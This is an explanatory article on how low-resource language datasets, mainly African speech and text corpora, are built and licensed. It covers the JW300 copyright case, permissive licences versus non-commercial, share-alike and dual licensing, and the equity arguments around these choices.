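# Licensing low-resource language datasets: permissive, non-commercial and controlled-access terms

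## How low-resource language datasets are made and who holds rights in them

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak it. Most of the world's languages are low-resource. Small groups of speakers, students and researchers often build the datasets that exist and publish them on terms that set who may train AI on them. Some give up all their rights, while others require users to apply, sign a contract or pay. People in the field disagree about which terms most benefit a language and its speakers, and the terms are hard to compare without knowing what goes into a dataset and who owns each part.

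A Setswana dataset from May 2026 illustrates most of the steps in making and licensing such datasets. About 8 million people speak Setswana, mainly in South Africa and Botswana. A group based mostly at the University of Pretoria collected tweets from 2021 and 2022, filtered them with language-identification software, and replaced usernames, links and other identifying details with placeholders (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*). Three undergraduate students of African languages, all native speakers paid the university's official hourly rate, separately labelled 3,565 of the tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. The group released the dataset under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), whose conditions are lighter for users in developing countries than for users elsewhere.

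The tweets, which people wrote for other purposes, are the source text, and the students' judgments are the labels. The students and the tweeters are both contributors, although the tweeters never volunteered and probably do not know they contributed. The Pretoria group is the dataset provider because it assembled the material, released it and chose the licence.

### Why the handwork matters

Having many speakers does not give a language much data. Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos (2022), in *Multilingual Open Text Release 1*, collected news in 44 languages and placed them on an existing scale from 0 (fewest resources) to 5. Sixteen came out at level 1, which means essentially no labelled data and very little of any other kind, and three at level 0. Wikipedia, a usual source of multilingual text for AI, had about 152,000 characters in Tigrinya, roughly a novella, and nothing in Northern Ndebele.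 Some material does exist offline. ∀, Orife and colleagues (2020), in *Masakhane*, complain that much of what linguists have gathered on African languages sits undigitised in private collections or in closed journals. (The ∀ stands for the whole community behind the paper.)

Okorie (2025), in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, lists the usual ways to make a dataset: reusing existing material, asking the public to donate data (as Mozilla's Common Voice project does with speech), or paying people to contribute. All three need speakers of the language and take time. For one set of African news translations, professional translators took one to four months to produce between 1,500 and 8,000 sentences per language, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025).

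Labelling requires the same knowledge, although it looks easier. The Setswana student annotators disagreed mostly over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which Abdulmumin and colleagues put down to the indirect or ironic phrasing of much Setswana political comment. Three multilingual models scored between 8.7 and 20.6 out of 100 at sorting the tweets before any training on the corpus, which is no better than guessing, and between 49.0 and 53.6 after it. That comparison slightly overstates the value of the labels for training, because the "before" score came from a crude fill-in-the-blank test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 56.8 with no labelled examples in its prompt (62.2 with a few). But all of these scores depended on the students' work, because the models were tested on tweets the students had labelled.

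### The layers of rights

A dataset legally consists of several layers, though it looks like one file and its licence usually appears as one line on a download page.

| Layer | In the Setswana corpus | Who usually holds the rights | Can the dataset provider license it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | The tweets | Whoever wrote it, or their employer or publisher | Only with the holder's permission |
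| Labels | "Positive", "negative" and so on | The annotators or their employer, if there is any right at all | Usually, if the annotators or employer agree |
| Compilation | The table of tweets and labels | The researchers who assembled it, or their institution | Yes |
| Sound recording | None | Whoever made the recording | Yes, within the funder's conditions |
| Personal data | Anything that still identifies a tweeter | The person concerned, under data-protection law | No; the provider needs consent or another legal ground |

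South African copyright law makes the author of a work its first owner, with exceptions such as work done in a job, and Nigerian law is similar. Courts in both countries require some independent effort but not much creativity for a work to be protected. A tweet of any length therefore probably belongs to its writer, and the Pretoria group cannot license it to anyone. The group collected the tweets through Twitter's academic interface, under the platform's terms for research, and then published the cleaned text without tweet identifiers. NOODL gives users permission for the group's own work on the tweets, but it cannot give them permission from the people who wrote the tweets.

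The group that makes a dataset mostly contributes the compilation. A one-word label such as "negative" is hardly a literary work, but South African and Nigerian statutes count tables and compilations of data as literary works. Okorie concludes that a labelled dataset can therefore qualify, with the researchers who curated or labelled it as its authors. Student annotators might then have a claim too, unless their arrangement with the university transfers it. Under both statutes, a dataset can qualify even if making it infringed the copyright in the source text, so a provider may have an enforceable right in an infringing dataset.

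Whoever holds rights in the source text can also bargain for rights in the annotations and translations made from it. The Pretoria researchers had spent years asking the South African Broadcasting Corporation, the country's public broadcaster, for permission to train language models on its news. After they sent a written proposal in April 2023, the broadcaster offered a free licence on condition that it would own any annotated datasets and translations the research produced. The researchers had planned to share their labels openly, but under these terms the broadcaster would have owned them and could have sold them. Earlier that year, a former board member had explained that the broadcaster was cautious because it got about 80% of its income from commerce and 3% from the state, and staff feared signing away revenue.

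Speech datasets also involve copyright in the recordings, which belongs to whoever makes them, according to *The NOODL license*, a February 2025 talk in Johannesburg by Melissa Omino. Omino heads CIPIT, a research centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi. She added that funders often set the licence in the grant agreement, before anyone has recorded a word. The people recorded have a claim under a different body of law. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, Okorie and Marivate (2024) point out that a database of donated voices can be one party's copyright work while the voices in it remain the donors' personal information. A provider who waives all copyright therefore does not waive the donors' rights over that information.

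### JW300 and the uncleared source text

JW300 is the best-known case of a dataset that lacked a right in its source texts. Agić and Vulić presented it in July 2019 as a parallel corpus, meaning the same texts in many languages with the sentences matched up. It covered more than 300 languages, with an average of about 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair. The text came from jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Later accounts often call JW300 a Bible corpus, but most of it came from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. It was much larger than the alternatives. For Yorùbá and English, *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) counts 459,871 sentence pairs from JW300 and 30,760 from the Bible.

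Masakhane is a volunteer network of African researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. It built JW300 into a ready-made program that ran on free hardware and let anyone train a model to translate from English into one of 101 African languages. By February 2020 the network had 144 participants from 17 African countries and results for 28 languages. By Okorie's count, it went on to build 45 models.

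On their conference poster for the JW300 corpus, Agić and Vulić gave its licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", meaning something like a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. Crawling and cleaning the text had not given anyone the right to license it. Few users seem to have heeded the warning in "-ish". *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021) describes the corpus as freely available for all non-commercial use, and *MMTAfrica* (2022) still lists it as its first source of parallel text.

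Masakhane asked CIPIT for legal advice, and its lawyers found that the copyright notice on jw.org expressly ruled out text and data mining (computational analysis of text in bulk). CIPIT then asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the Jehovah's Witnesses declined. Hutchinson's *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) and a case study titled *Masakhane* both date the advice to 2023, which is probably a little late. Palen-Michel and colleagues, writing in 2022, had already found JW300 unavailable because its distributors had no permission from the copyright holders. Teresa Hackett of Electronic Information for Libraries, a library organisation, reports the advice and the refusal in her account of a conference in South Africa on 23–27 January 2023, where researchers described their experience with the data. It seems most likely that JW300 went offline by 2022, that the advice and the refusal followed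 by about the end of that year, and that outsiders heard about them in 2023.

No court ruled on this. Hackett notes that a researcher in the United States might have had a legal defence while one in Kenya or Ghana had a weaker one or none, and that Masakhane stopped using the data because its legal position was uncertain. She writes that the existing models survive and only the data is out of use, but according to the case study, the project could no longer deploy or share the models. Researchers kept citing the corpus, which had more than 180 citations by March 2024. After Luo and Luganda disappeared from JW300, translation researchers fell back on Bible verses, which gave them about 31,000 aligned sentences.

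Omino recalls Masakhane's members asking her how an American company could own the copyright in African languages. Copyright covers particular texts, so nobody owns a language such as Zulu. But where one publisher's translations are the only large collection of matched sentences in a language, this distinction does little to help someone trying to build a translation system.

Dataset makers have found several ways to avoid distributing material they lack permission to share. One is to link to the material instead of copying it. *JWSign* (2023), a sign-language corpus, consists of links to videos on jw.org and a program that loads them. Its makers read the site's terms as allowing non-commercial use and wrote to the organisation's lawyers to confirm this, but had received no reply when they published. Users must still download the videos and deal with the site's terms themselves, and the makers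 had not asked all of the roughly 1,500 people on screen for consent. Another way is to distribute annotations without the text. *Using the Annotated Bibliography as a Resource for Indicative Summarization* proposed this in 2002, with users contacting the texts' authors themselves. A third is to choose a source that needs no permission. Palen-Michel and colleagues used Voice of America news, which is in the public domain because US government employees write it, and filtered out agency stories that were not.

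Some providers admit that they lack rights in the text they distribute. *ICJ-Graph* (2026), a corpus of documents from the International Court of Justice, attaches a "usage request" for credit and non-commercial use to the material from the court's website. A provider without rights in the text probably can't honestly attach stronger terms.

Masakhane responded by collecting new data from speakers, so its later datasets had a provider with rights it could license.

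### Licence and contract

People call all of these terms licences, but some rely on copyright and others on agreement, and the two kinds bind different people. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, start from an old English case, Thomas v Sorrell, in which the judge held that a licence transfers no property and "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". A copyright licence gets its force from copyright's ban on copying, so it applies wherever the work goes. Someone who finds the Setswana corpus on a stranger's server still needs permission to copy it, even if they have never heard of NOODL, and NOODL is the licence that offers that permission. But if a country's law gives the table no copyright, or an exception lets people copy it anyway, they need no permission and can ignore the conditions.

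A contract can restrict how a dataset is used even if no one holds copyright in it. The parties can agree that the user will pay, report results or keep the files private, but the contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a university signs a contract for a speech corpus and one of its students posts a copy online. The provider can pursue the university for breach of contract. But the provider may have little claim against a company that downloads the posted copy, unless the provider also holds copyright in the recordings.

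JW300 involved both copyright and contract. The case study treats the mining ban on jw.org as a contract term that could bar a use copyright exceptions would otherwise permit, except where statute prevents this, as EU law does for research organisations. That argument is strongest against someone who took text from the site itself, though even then it depends on whether local law treats a website notice as an agreement. It is weak against a student who downloaded the corpus from OPUS, a platform for parallel texts, because the student had no agreement with the Jehovah's Witnesses. Copyright still applied to the student, and OPUS promises to take down files on a rights holder's legitimate request.

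### The range of terms

The table orders the main kinds of terms from most open to most closed, based on what a company must do before it trains a commercial model on the data.

| Terms | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CC0, a waiver of rights | Nothing | Datasets whose funders insist on it |
| CC BY | Give credit | MasakhaNER, African-language text with names labelled; Multilingual Open Text |
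| Share-alike (CC BY-SA) | Give credit and release adapted versions under the same licence | MakerereNLP, text and speech in East African languages |
| Non-commercial (CC BY-NC) | Get separate permission | JW300, by its makers' own loose label |
| Tiered | Depends on who and where the company is | The Setswana corpus, under NOODL |
| Controlled access | Register, win approval, sign or pay | Datasets from LORELEI, a US defence research programme, for a fee or subscription |

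Tiered licences are hard to place on a scale from permissive to controlled access because their terms depend on the user. For a developer in Nairobi, NOODL is close to a share-alike licence, but a large foreign company has to offer something in return and may find it closer to controlled access.

Many datasets are missing from the table because they have no written terms. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Kolobe and Monyebodi, 2026) scored 249 African projects on their copyright status, the clarity of their licences, the legal basis for their use of data and whether anyone had analysed the intellectual property. This rough scoring put 144 of the projects at medium legal risk. Where copyright applies, others may not copy a dataset without a licence or an exception, even if its makers meant to give it away.

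## Permissive licences and the argument over them

Dataset makers who want to give their work away often use CC0 or CC BY, standard terms published by the non-profit Creative Commons. Both give a student in Kampala and a large company in California the same rights, and people disagree about whether that helps or harms the speakers of a low-resource language.

### What CC0 and CC BY 4.0 allow and require

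CC0 is a waiver and not strictly a licence. The provider gives up copyright and related rights worldwide, as far as the law allows, and anyone may then copy, alter, sell or train on the dataset without crediting its makers. Some countries do not let authors give up every right. Okorie and Omino point to moral rights in Europe, which include an author's right to be named. Where the waiver fails, the provider instead grants everyone an unconditional licence, again as far as the law allows.

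CC BY 4.0 permits the same uses, including commercial ones, but with conditions. Anyone who shares the dataset, or an altered version of it, must name the creators, keep the copyright and licence notices, link to the source where practicable, and say whether they changed anything. They can do this in any reasonable way, often by linking to a page with the details. They may not add legal terms or technical locks that stop recipients from using the material as the licence allows. The provider cannot withdraw permission from a user who complies. A user who breaks the conditions loses permission automatically but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

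CC BY requires people to give credit when they share the data, but not when they use it in private. A company that trains a model on a CC BY speech corpus and releases only the model has not shared any recordings. It probably owes no credit, unless the law treats the model as an altered version of the data, which is disputed.

Credit also means less as developers combine more datasets. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta speech-recognition system that covers more than 1,600 languages. It cites about twenty public datasets by name, then mentions "an internal dataset of publicly available speech recordings" without saying whose recordings those were. One of the cited datasets is Common Voice, to which more than a million people have given recordings, and the citation is to a 2020 paper with ten authors. In practice, most credit can go no further than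 this, because a model's output does not show which recordings shaped it. The citation tells readers who organised the collection, but it does not name the speakers in a particular village or language group.

Licence information also becomes less reliable as people copy data from each other. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, a developer has published a Lingala and Shona speech corpus assembled from several earlier ones. The page gives a licence for some parts, but for others only the phrase "upstream terms" and a link to the source. It lists recordings from AfriVoice, a collection by the Rwandan organisation Digital Umuganda, as CC BY, while the platform's *WaxalNLP* page lists AfriVoice as share-alike. A developer who builds on the combined corpus could easily credit the wrong people and state the wrong licence.

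### The case for permissive terms

Supporters of permissive terms argue that data in these languages is scarce, so people need to pool it. Nobody can tell in advance who will make the best use of the data, so they argue that every restriction shuts out some people who would have served speakers. They also hold that speakers gain mainly from technology that works in their language, more than from payment or control over the data. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) start from scarcity in *WAXAL*, where they name the shortage of large, good and permissively licensed speech corpora as the main obstacle to speech technology in African languages.

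These steps can be tested on three speech collections. The largest is Common Voice, run by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, with volunteers who read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) reports that version 24 held 38,932 hours in 289 languages, of which volunteers had checked 25,886. In June 2026, Mozilla's *Release live* for version 26 reported a further 598 hours. The licence is CC0, but Mozilla also forbids downloaders to re-host the files, which CC0 alone would allow. Meta is among the funders, and Keren and colleagues write that its money helped more than 170 new language communities join.

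WAXAL is Google's collection of African speech, named after the Wolof word for "speak". African universities and companies, including the University of Ghana, Makerere University in Uganda and Digital Umuganda, gathered it between 2021 and 2024. Google and the Gates Foundation funded the work on condition that the data would be openly accessible. The transcribed part grew from about 1,250 hours at the launch, according to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, to 1,846 hours in March, according to Siyavora and Diack (2026) in *WAXAL*, a Google Research post. Diack and colleagues now report 2,340 hours in 19 languages from 5,021 speakers, who described pictures in their own words. Another 11,760 hours have no transcripts.

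Both Google Research publications on WAXAL say the whole collection is under CC BY 4.0. But in early 2026, the dataset's Hugging Face page gave CC BY only for the University of Ghana's part, which covers 5 of the 19 transcribed languages. The parts from Makerere, Digital Umuganda and the other partners were under CC BY-SA. Google says its partners kept ownership of what they collected, so most likely each partner chose its own terms and Google described the whole collection using the most open licence. The page tells users to check the licence for each language, and a company that wants to mix WAXAL with its own closed data should do so.

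The University of Pretoria's Swivuriso dataset, named after the Xitsonga word for "proverbs", contains about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, recorded from paid contributors (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025). A grant from the Gates Foundation and a gift from Meta funded the work. The dataset is licensed under CC BY 4.0, but the team also published an ethical use statement that restricts uses such as voice cloning. The statement's legal force is doubtful because CC BY permits use for any purpose, and it works better as a request.

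### Scarcity and pooling

Before Swivuriso, data in these languages was very scarce. Marivate and colleagues count a total of nine hours of recordings from 28 speakers across six South African languages in Common Voice 21. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) notes that the great majority of Africa's more than 2,000 languages had no open speech-recognition model.

More hours of training data help, up to a point. The Pretoria team trained the same model on 50, 150 and 250 hours of each Swivuriso language. In isiXhosa, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript) fell from 39.6% with 50 hours to 26.1% with 150 and 24.2% with 250. In Xitsonga it fell from 24.6% to 12.7%. In Tshivenda it stopped improving after 150 hours, at about 14%.

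Variety seems to matter as much as quantity. NCHLT, an older South African corpus, has 560 hours of people reading prompts. A model trained on it had a word error rate of 14% on NCHLT's own test recordings and 71% on Swivuriso, which includes spontaneous speech. A model trained on Swivuriso had a word error rate of 24% on Swivuriso's test recordings and 29% on NCHLT. This favours pooling datasets, because a model trained on several kinds of recording will handle new ones better, and no single small provider is likely to collect every kind.

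But scarcity explains only part of the problem. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026), in *BuzzASR*, point out that at least 1,000 languages already have ten or more hours of transcribed speech, which developers have mostly used for huge multilingual models or one-off projects in a single language. On this view, many languages lack someone to train a dedicated model on the existing data. Permissive terms help here too, because they let an outsider do this without writing to a hundred providers for permission.

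A permissive licence does not produce data, however. Common Voice's core datasets all have the same terms but differ enormously in size. Mozilla's datasheets, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), list 3,891 hours from 36,911 speakers for Catalan, more than the 3,766 hours for English. Mbum, a language of Cameroon, has ten hours from seven speakers. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) shows that Pashto, which has more than 60 million speakers, went from 1.49 recorded hours in mid-2023 to 2,769 in 2025, though volunteers had checked only 976 of them. The licence, CC0, was the same before and after that growth, so it evidently did not put volunteers off, but something else must have caused the growth, most likely organised campaigns by speakers.

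### Who used the data

Mozilla probably could not have predicted who would benefit most from Common Voice. Singh and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained a separate copy of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech model, for each of 102 languages. They had Common Voice recordings for 77 of the languages. For the other 25 they had only FLEURS, which contains about ten hours per language of native speakers reading translated Wikipedia sentences. Their models were the most accurate open models in 27 languages. Meta's researchers trained Omnilingual ASR on Common Voice, FLEURS, a Nigerian collection called NaijaVoices and many other datasets, and released the models openly. They also list African Next Voices, the project that includes Swivuriso, among the partner-made data in the training corpus.

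Siyavora and Diack list several pieces of research that came out of the WAXAL project, including an open dataset of Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering, and a comparison of how four speech models improve with more data in 13 African languages. Google credits this work to its partners, so it shows more about what collectors could do with their own data than about what outsiders could. The Lingala and Shona corpus on Hugging Face, which takes some of its test recordings from WAXAL, is better, though modest, evidence of unplanned reuse.

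All of this reuse produced papers, free models or other datasets. A non-commercial term would probably have allowed the university work, and it is arguable whether it would have stopped Meta. The cases therefore support the claim that outsiders should be able to use the data without asking, but they are much weaker evidence that licences need to let companies sell what they make from it. The best evidence for that would be a paid product that serves speakers well and that a non-commercial term would have prevented, and none of these three datasets has yet led to a clear example.

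Restrictions probably shut out people who could do useful work with the data, although it is hard to know how many. Marivate and colleagues write that datasets with restricted access are difficult to obtain for many researchers, especially in poorer countries, who are often the people the restrictions are meant to favour. Okorie and Omino, who criticise permissive licences, accept that combining datasets under different licences creates legal uncertainty. This can happen even with two fairly open licences. Someone who merges WAXAL's Ewe recordings, under CC BY, with its Luganda recordings, under CC BY-SA, has to work out whether the whole must be released as share-alike.

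### Accuracy gains

The last step of the case, that speakers gain mainly from working technology, needs evidence that open data makes technology work, and there is plenty for speech recognition. In each row of the table, researchers tested an existing model, trained it further on the open data and tested it again.

| Further training on | Starting model | Languages and measure | Errors before | Errors after |
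|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice and FLEURS | Whisper-large-v3 | 102 languages, median, characters | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| WAXAL | Whisper-large-v3 | 19 African languages, average, words | 122.5% | 51.2% |
| WAXAL | Gemma 3n 2B, a small Google language model that accepts audio | The same 19 | 98.1% | 43.4% |
| WAXAL | MMS-1B, a Meta speech model | The same 19 (17 before training) | 51.2% | 42.3% |
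| Swivuriso | Whisper-large-v3-turbo | Setswana, words | 223% | 13% |
| Swivuriso | Whisper-large-v3-turbo | Xitsonga, words | 190% | 12% |

The gains in the first row were largest in the languages where Whisper had performed worst. Among the 51 languages with the highest error rates, the median reduction in character errors was by a factor of about 3.5. The WAXAL rows are not comparable with the Swivuriso rows, which look more impressive, because they come from different recordings and one set gives an average while the other gives the most dramatic cases.

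Diack and colleagues tested the WAXAL-trained models on recordings from other projects to check whether they had only learned WAXAL's recording conditions. After training on WAXAL, Whisper's word error rate fell from 83% to 28% on Lingala sentences from FLEURS, and its average across four languages in Common Voice fell from 128% to 68%. The error rate of Meta's MMS rose from 36% to 42% on FLEURS, but Meta had trained the original model on FLEURS, so it started with an advantage on that test.

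Training on WAXAL did not guarantee a good result. Whisper still had an error rate of 106% on Malagasy because it got stuck repeating short words, while Gemma reached 23% with the same recordings. In Amharic, the error rates were 93% for Whisper and 41% for Gemma. Diack and colleagues trace the Amharic failure partly to the way Whisper splits Ethiopic letters into fragments. Singh and colleagues gave Whisper a new vocabulary for each language and cut character errors more than sixfold in some of them, including Amharic. The two groups worked separately, with different data and methods, but the second may have solved a problem the first ran into, which is the kind of unplanned benefit that supporters of openness hope for.

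Open data has also widened the range of languages that speech technology covers. Omnilingual ASR includes more than 500 languages that no earlier speech-recognition system had supported. On 32 languages that Meta's researchers held out of training, a version of the model given ten transcribed recordings as examples had a character error rate of 14.4%, against 26.3% for the best version without examples. Speakers of an unsupported language could therefore get a rough transcription system from a handful of recordings. Open data was only part of the training mix, which also included commercially licensed recordings and Meta's internal collections.

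How much speakers gain depends on how accurate the transcripts need to be. Gemma's average word error rate after training on WAXAL was 43%, which would make dictating a letter tedious. Searching an archive of radio programmes might still work, because a search needs only some of the words to be right. Diack and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether the transcripts kept the speaker's meaning, and its average score was 0.67 to 0.74 out of 1, depending on the scoring method. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic gave similar scores to about a hundred of the same examples. Setswana, with a 13% word error rate, is much closer to everyday use.

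### The equity argument

Okorie and Omino accept that open data improves AI, but they object to how the benefits are distributed. Standard open licences give every user the same permission, but the results are unequal because what someone can make from a dataset depends as much on their computing power, capital, staff and internet access as on the data. A large company can turn the data into a product while local developers are still applying for grants, then set a price that the contributors' own communities cannot pay. Okorie and Omino call this inequity, meaning inequality that comes from systematic unfairness, and conclude that a licence should require more of users with more resources.

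They illustrate the argument with a story. Four African friends, among them a Setswana content creator and a data scientist with a start-up, organise a labelled dataset in 20 African languages, and their funder applies CC0. Soon afterwards a global technology company uses the data for a commercial translation tool, priced far beyond the reach of the schools, town halls and start-ups that helped to make the dataset. The contributors feel betrayed. The story is not a documented case and names no real company or product. Its characters stand for people the two authors talked to at conferences, workshops and dinners between 2019 and 2024.

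The first part of the argument has documented support, some of it from the datasets above. The Pretoria team trained its Swivuriso models on one machine with two graphics processors. It stopped after a fixed number of steps because it lacked the resources to continue until the models stopped improving, and it skipped a full search for the best settings. Google's team trained 192 models on WAXAL, using a newer generation of processors. Meta trained its largest speech encoder, which has seven billion parameters, on about 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. So the people who recorded Swivuriso could not make as much use of it as a large company could, even though the licence gives both the same rights.

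Local developers still benefit from open releases despite this gap in resources. With two processors, the Pretoria team cut Whisper's error rate in Setswana from 223% to 13%, because OpenAI had released the model for anyone to adapt, much as the WAXAL partners released their recordings. Local developers in these languages depend heavily on models that large companies give away, and they would be worse off if everyone became less open.

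The second part, about arriving first and charging high prices, is weaker as it stands. Meta, the largest documented corporate user of these datasets, gave its speech models away. Free models could still hurt local companies, because a start-up that sells Setswana transcription has a harder time finding customers and investors when a free alternative exists. A duty to keep prices low would not address that harm, which comes from free models rather than high prices.

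The four friends in the story still have their dataset, because a dataset isn't used up when a company trains on it. Schools that cannot afford the company's tool are worse off than before only if the company's arrival stopped someone else from building a cheaper one, and showing that would take evidence from a real market. The stronger argument is that, in fairness, people who supplied the material have a claim to a share of what others make from it, even if nobody took anything away from them.

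## Non-commercial and share-alike terms

A provider who wants something back from companies can use two existing Creative Commons conditions that require more than credit. The non-commercial term (NC) does not allow users to make money from the data, so a company that wants to do so has to negotiate with the provider. The share-alike term (SA) allows commercial use, but anyone who publishes an adapted version must release it under the same licence. A provider can combine the two, as in CC BY-NC-SA.

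### What counts as non-commercial

The Creative Commons licence defines a non-commercial use as one "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, the word "primarily" is there because hardly any activity is wholly free of commerce. The test is the main purpose of the use, not the kind of user, so a company can use a dataset non-commercially and a charity can use one commercially. The definition gives no examples apart from a rule on file-sharing. Creative Commons reports few real disputes over the meaning, but it is not a party to the licences and its interpretation does not bind a court.

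Suppose a start-up in Accra wants to train a translation app on a corpus of Twi and English sentences licensed under CC BY-NC-SA, then sell the app. This use is clearly commercial, even if the start-up is small, Ghanaian or losing money. Unless an exception in copyright law covers its copying, the start-up needs separate permission before it trains the model. In its guidance on AI training, which deliberately takes the most cautious reading, Creative Commons applies the non-commercial term to every stage from copying the data to sharing the finished model. Giving the app away to win customers for a paid service would probably count as commercial too, because the definition covers commercial advantage as well as payment.

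A university trains a model on the same corpus and posts the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to use for any purpose. Its own use looks non-commercial if it earns nothing from the model, but it may not be allowed to let others sell what they build from the weights. If the weights legally count as an adapted version of the corpus, the university must release them under CC BY-NC-SA and cannot allow sales. If they do not, the corpus licence does not apply to the weights, and a company could benefit from the corpus without dealing with its provider. Whether the weights count as an adaptation is unsettled, and the answer may depend on the country and on how much of the text the model has memorised.

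If a foreign firm trains on other data and only tests its product on the corpus, the test still sounds like use for commercial advantage. The firm sells nothing made from the sentences, but it copies them, and it presumably runs the test to improve or advertise something it sells. A researcher at the same firm who publishes a comparison of many systems, including competitors', has a better claim to non-commercial use. A careful firm would ask for permission before testing its product.

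A charity's use of a corpus may still be commercial when a ministry pays for the work. If the ministry gives a grant towards free health messages in Twi, the money seems incidental to the main purpose. If the charity sells translation to the ministry in competition with companies, it looks much more like a business. Real contracts often fall somewhere between these cases, and the corpus provider can remove the doubt by granting extra permission in advance.

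Of the four, the definition gives a definite answer only for the start-up. Okorie and Omino list this uncertainty as a drawback of NC licences, along with lost income for the people who make the data.

### Free for research, paid for business

An NC term restricts users but not the provider, who can offer the same data to companies on other terms. Under this arrangement, usually called dual licensing, research use is free and businesses pay. It addresses a problem in the second of Okorie and Omino's invented stories, in which two Kenyans build a dataset of labelled crop photographs. Their start-up grant requires the project to pay for itself eventually. A licence that requires only credit would bring in no money. One that forbids both commercial use and adaptation would also bring in none unless someone paid for an exemption, and it would stop other people from improving the data.

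GhanaNLP, a volunteer group working on Ghanaian languages, has tried dual licensing. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (Gyamfi, Azunre et al., 2026) presents 41,513 sentences in local languages, each paired with an English translation: 14,875 in Twi, 11,652 in Ga, and about 5,000 each in Fante, Kusaal and Ewe. Google funded the work, including payment for professional translators. Researchers and teachers can use the corpora free under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Companies must request a paid licence from the group, which considers each request separately. The paper gives no price and reports no sales, so it shows how a group can set up dual licensing but not whether the scheme brings in money.

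Five of the seven authors also list an affiliation with Khaya AI, a company linked to the group. GhanaNLP trained the first versions of Khaya's translation system on these corpora, and the service now translates between English and all five languages. In a pilot, training on the filtered sentences raised Khaya's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) by 15% compared with training on unfiltered data. Khaya comes closer than anything in Common Voice or WAXAL to what critics of permissive licences want, which is for the people who made the data to also run a product built on it. But Khaya's founders would have had the data first under any licence, and the paper offers no evidence that the service would have failed if GhanaNLP had chosen CC BY.

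To sell a competing app, however, the start-up in Accra must buy permission from GhanaNLP, whose leading members work for the start-up's rival. Nothing suggests that GhanaNLP has refused anyone or overcharged, but it has a conflict of interest, which it could reduce by publishing a standard price and contract.

A provider also cannot sell rights it does not hold. GhanaNLP's sources include Wikipedia, translations of *Oliver Twist*, regional newspapers, school textbooks and the Ga-Dangme Bible. It can license its own translators' work, but a buyer would still need permission from the newspapers and textbook publishers. A company that pays for a licence usually wants a promise that nobody else will sue, and GhanaNLP would struggle to make one. Dual licensing suits a provider that collects new speech or writing from people who have agreed to it, because it can clear all the rights before selling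 any.

### Adding bans to a Creative Commons licence

GhanaNLP adds its own conditions to CC BY-NC-SA. It forbids military applications and the removal of cultural or dialectal references, and it requires users to keep the original metadata. It also asks anyone who wants to redistribute the corpora or make derivative works to contact it, although it lists derivative works released under the same licence as a permitted use.

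The standard licence lets anyone share and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes without asking permission. It would allow an army to train a translation tool on the Kusaal sentences for its own patrols, since the army would not be selling anything, but GhanaNLP forbids this use. The standard licence also allows users to delete dialect labels, because that is a form of adaptation. It is less clear whether the metadata rule goes beyond the standard licence, which already requires users to keep credits and notices.

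Creative Commons' *Modifying the CC licenses* bars anyone who adds a restriction that narrows the standard permission from using the Creative Commons name for the result. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) repeats the rule and explains that people need to be able to rely on the standard terms whenever they see the label. Extra permissions are allowed, so GhanaNLP may keep its clause letting governments and non-governmental organisations use the corpora for public benefit, which would also help the charity with the ministry contract. The military ban is not compatible with the label because it narrows the standard permission.

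The ban could still have force, since a copyright holder can set whatever terms it likes if it doesn't call them a Creative Commons licence. The problem is that GhanaNLP presents the ban alongside the standard licence. A user who finds the corpora labelled "CC BY-NC-SA 4.0" can argue that GhanaNLP has already granted the standard permission, which it cannot take back from people who comply. GhanaNLP could reply that the user saw and accepted the extra conditions, but this would not work against someone who got the files elsewhere and never saw them. The group could turn the bans into requests, which Creative Commons encourages people to respect where reasonable. Or it could publish its own licence under a different name, as the Esethu team did, starting from a non-commercial licence. Users would then have to read an unfamiliar document, and many would probably not bother with the corpora.

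### Share-alike and the merging problem

Share-alike is meant to stop a company from taking an open corpus, improving it and closing off the improved version. Szkalej and Senftleben, in *Share Alike and ML*, describe it as a protection against misappropriation that many shared-knowledge projects rely on. Share-alike applies more narrowly than the NC term because the duty begins only when a company shares its adapted version. A company that corrects a share-alike corpus and keeps the corrections on its own servers has no share-alike duty. An NC term also covers private copying, wherever copying needs permission.

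Non-commercial and share-alike terms both complicate combining corpora. A researcher might have one corpus under CC BY, one under CC BY-SA, such as the East African text and speech from MakerereNLP, and one under CC BY-NC-SA, such as GhanaNLP's. The researcher first has to work out whether the combination is a collection or an adaptation. A collection puts the three corpora side by side, unchanged, and each keeps its own licence. All three licences allow this, but a company that downloads the collection may not use the GhanaNLP corpus commercially.

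An adaptation changes the material enough to make a new work, for example by translating it. In the European Union, where the law gives the makers of some databases a separate right, simply pooling the rows may also count as adaptation. If a researcher holds this right in a new database that includes a substantial part of a share-alike one, the licence treats the new database as an adaptation.

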